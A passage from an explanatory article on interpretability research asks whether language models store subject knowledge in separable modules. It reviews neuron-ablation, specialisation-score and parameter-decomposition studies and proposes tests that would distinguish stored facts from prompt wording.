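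An expert contains many neurons. Even if the neurons for maths and general reasoning were completely separate, some of both could be in the same expert, and disabling it would harm both abilities. Disabling the 16 experts is also a far larger intervention than disabling 0.1% of neurons, because they make up an eighth of all the experts.

The two studies also use different categories. Han and colleagues put maths and code in the same domain, so shared neurons count as evidence for a module of formal reasoning. Salomone and colleagues treat them as separate abilities, so damage that spreads from the code family to maths counts against a module. But both studies suggest that maths and code share parts. Similarly, a family that served both Spanish and Arabic would fail as a Spanish module but could belong to a broader language module.

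The result also depends on the choice of standard, because averages can hide heavy damage to a single task. In the main experiment, all four domains pass the one-third rule when it is applied to averages from the 46 tasks. In Qwen 2.5 32B, social reasoning fails when the neurons are set to zero, and the overall result fails with the top 5% of neurons. Neurons thus seem to be functionally separated, but whether a set of them counts as a module depends on its size and the kind of damage.

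### Does a model sort its knowledge by subject?

Neither study tests where facts are stored, because a task can have its own neurons without those neurons storing the facts it uses. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. By changing between 1 and 64 individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, they could usually make a model carry out a task that the prompt didn't specify, such as naming a country's capital. With so few changes, choosing numbers from several layers clearly worked better than choosing them all from one layer.

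The changes were tested on examples that hadn't been used to find them, so the chosen numbers can't contain each country's capital. The numbers probably determine which property the model looks up.

In *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that specialise in particular knowledge. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of 525 people, places, events and other subjects from Wikipedia and tested 20 open models on them. For each subject, they identified the neurons whose activations differed most between questions about it and 50 questions about other subjects. The study measures specialisation by individual subject, not by broad types of knowledge such as history or biology.

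They then set the selected neurons to zero in every layer except the first five and calculated a specialisation score:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{|A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{subject}}|}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{other}}$ and $A_{\text{subject}}$ are the model's accuracies on the other subjects and on the chosen subject after the removal, and $A_{\text{before}}$ is its original accuracy. If a model's accuracy is 0.80 originally, and afterwards 0.70 on other subjects and 0.50 on the chosen one, its PSS is 0.25. Hong and colleagues averaged the score over removals of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the neurons.

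Models with higher accuracy on the questions also had higher specialisation scores, with a correlation of 0.92. Part of this correlation may come from how the score is defined. A model that answers 30% of four-option questions correctly can lose only 5 percentage points before it reaches chance, while a model at 80% can lose 55. This can't explain all the differences in specialisation, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B and 1.8B both scored 0.61 on the questions but had specialisation scores of 0.019 and 0.044. The 14B version had a specialisation score of 0.184.

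Specialisation also increased during the training of OLMo-2 7B, mostly in the later stages. In two models, it was higher for subjects with more popular Wikipedia pages. Popular subjects probably occur more often in the training data, so a subject may need to appear many times in training before some of a model's neurons become specific to it.

Hong and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B further on texts about ten subjects. In Llama, updating only the most active neurons raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67, while updating an equal number of random neurons lowered it to 0.58. Updating all MLP neurons raised it to 0.63. The ranking was the same in Qwen. This suggests that a model uses new information more easily if it enters neurons that already respond to the subject, but the reported spread, 0.1 to 0.3, is larger than the differences in accuracy.

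The results don't establish that each subject has its own module. Hong and colleagues selected neurons with the same questions that they later used to measure the damage, so a neuron could qualify by responding to the wording of those questions. Removing neurons that respond only to the name "Harry Potter" would lower accuracy on questions about Harry Potter, wherever the model stores the facts. When half of a layer's neurons are removed, a larger drop in accuracy on one subject is evidence that those neurons matter more for that subject, but not that its facts are stored separately.

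### Splitting the weights themselves

Neurons may also be the wrong unit. If one neuron serves several functions, or one function uses small portions of many neurons, removing whole neurons will blur the boundaries. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore split each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

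Each piece responds to one direction in the input, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. Like ROME's edits, the pieces are rank-one matrices.

The training procedure looks for pieces that together reproduce the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one prediction. The model's output must also stay the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed. This requirement exposes pieces that cancel each other, because removing only one of them changes the output. To find such cases, the procedure searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

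Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Pieces of attention weights usually spanned several heads. The researchers also grouped some pieces into larger components. One component, for left angle brackets, has pieces in layers 1 and 2, which makes it a candidate for a module that spans layers, although it concerns formatting and not facts.

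In a case closer to stored knowledge, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Six pieces were enough to raise it to 0.895. Four of them, in the layer 0 MLP and layer 3 attention, carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost". The other two, in the layer 2 MLP, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

These six pieces fail the stricter test, although they look like a small module. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to remove only some of the other pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand such removals had 150 pieces, and the probability could still fall to 0.443. The additional pieces apparently include some that suppress competing predictions. The six are therefore sufficient when all the others are removed, but they don't explain how the full model reaches its answer.

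For "The prince lost", the corresponding set had 160 pieces, and 95 of them were also in the princess's set at the same positions. So most of what the model needs to predict "her" is not specific to princesses. The pieces that carry female gender were missing from the prince's set, which makes them the best candidates for storing the association. But one of them also responds to scientific text, so removing it might harm more than the model's knowledge of gender.

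The method is still approximate. When random combinations of the unneeded pieces were removed, the decomposed model predicted text only as well as the original had after 27% of its training. This work also does not show whether pieces for facts in a large model would be as easy to separate.

### What would show a module of knowledge

The main difficulty is to distinguish a fact from the words and question format used to test it. Suppose researchers find parts that seem to hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, using the prompt "The capital of France is". Removing those parts should have different effects depending on what they do:

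| Test prompt | Parts store the fact | Parts recognise "France" | Parts promote "Paris" | Parts handle questions about capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "France is governed from the city of" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| "The currency of France is the" | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| "The Louvre is in the city of" | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
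| "The capital of Japan is" | Works | Works | Works | Fails |

Only the first column of results would point to the fact itself. Prompts in other languages would also help, especially for a module like the Arabic one in Command A+. If disabling those experts made the model worse at Arabic but it could still answer English questions about Arab history, the module would handle the Arabic language rather than knowledge about the Arab world.

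If a module stores knowledge of a whole field, such as chemistry, its neurons or experts should also affect facts that researchers didn't use to find the module. Removing them should harm both multiple-choice and written answers about chemistry, but not answers to history questions in the same formats. Removing very active neurons or experts may do damage whatever they store, so researchers also need to check that removing random ones that are equally active on chemistry questions does much less damage.

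Researchers should choose the size of the set and the standard for selectivity in advance, then report both the average and the worst damage to other subjects. Self-repair can hide a loss, so they should measure logits too. If knowledge of chemistry survives, they should remove the suspected parts together with possible backups. Restoring the suspected parts in a model that has lost the rest of its chemistry-specific weights would test whether those parts are sufficient.
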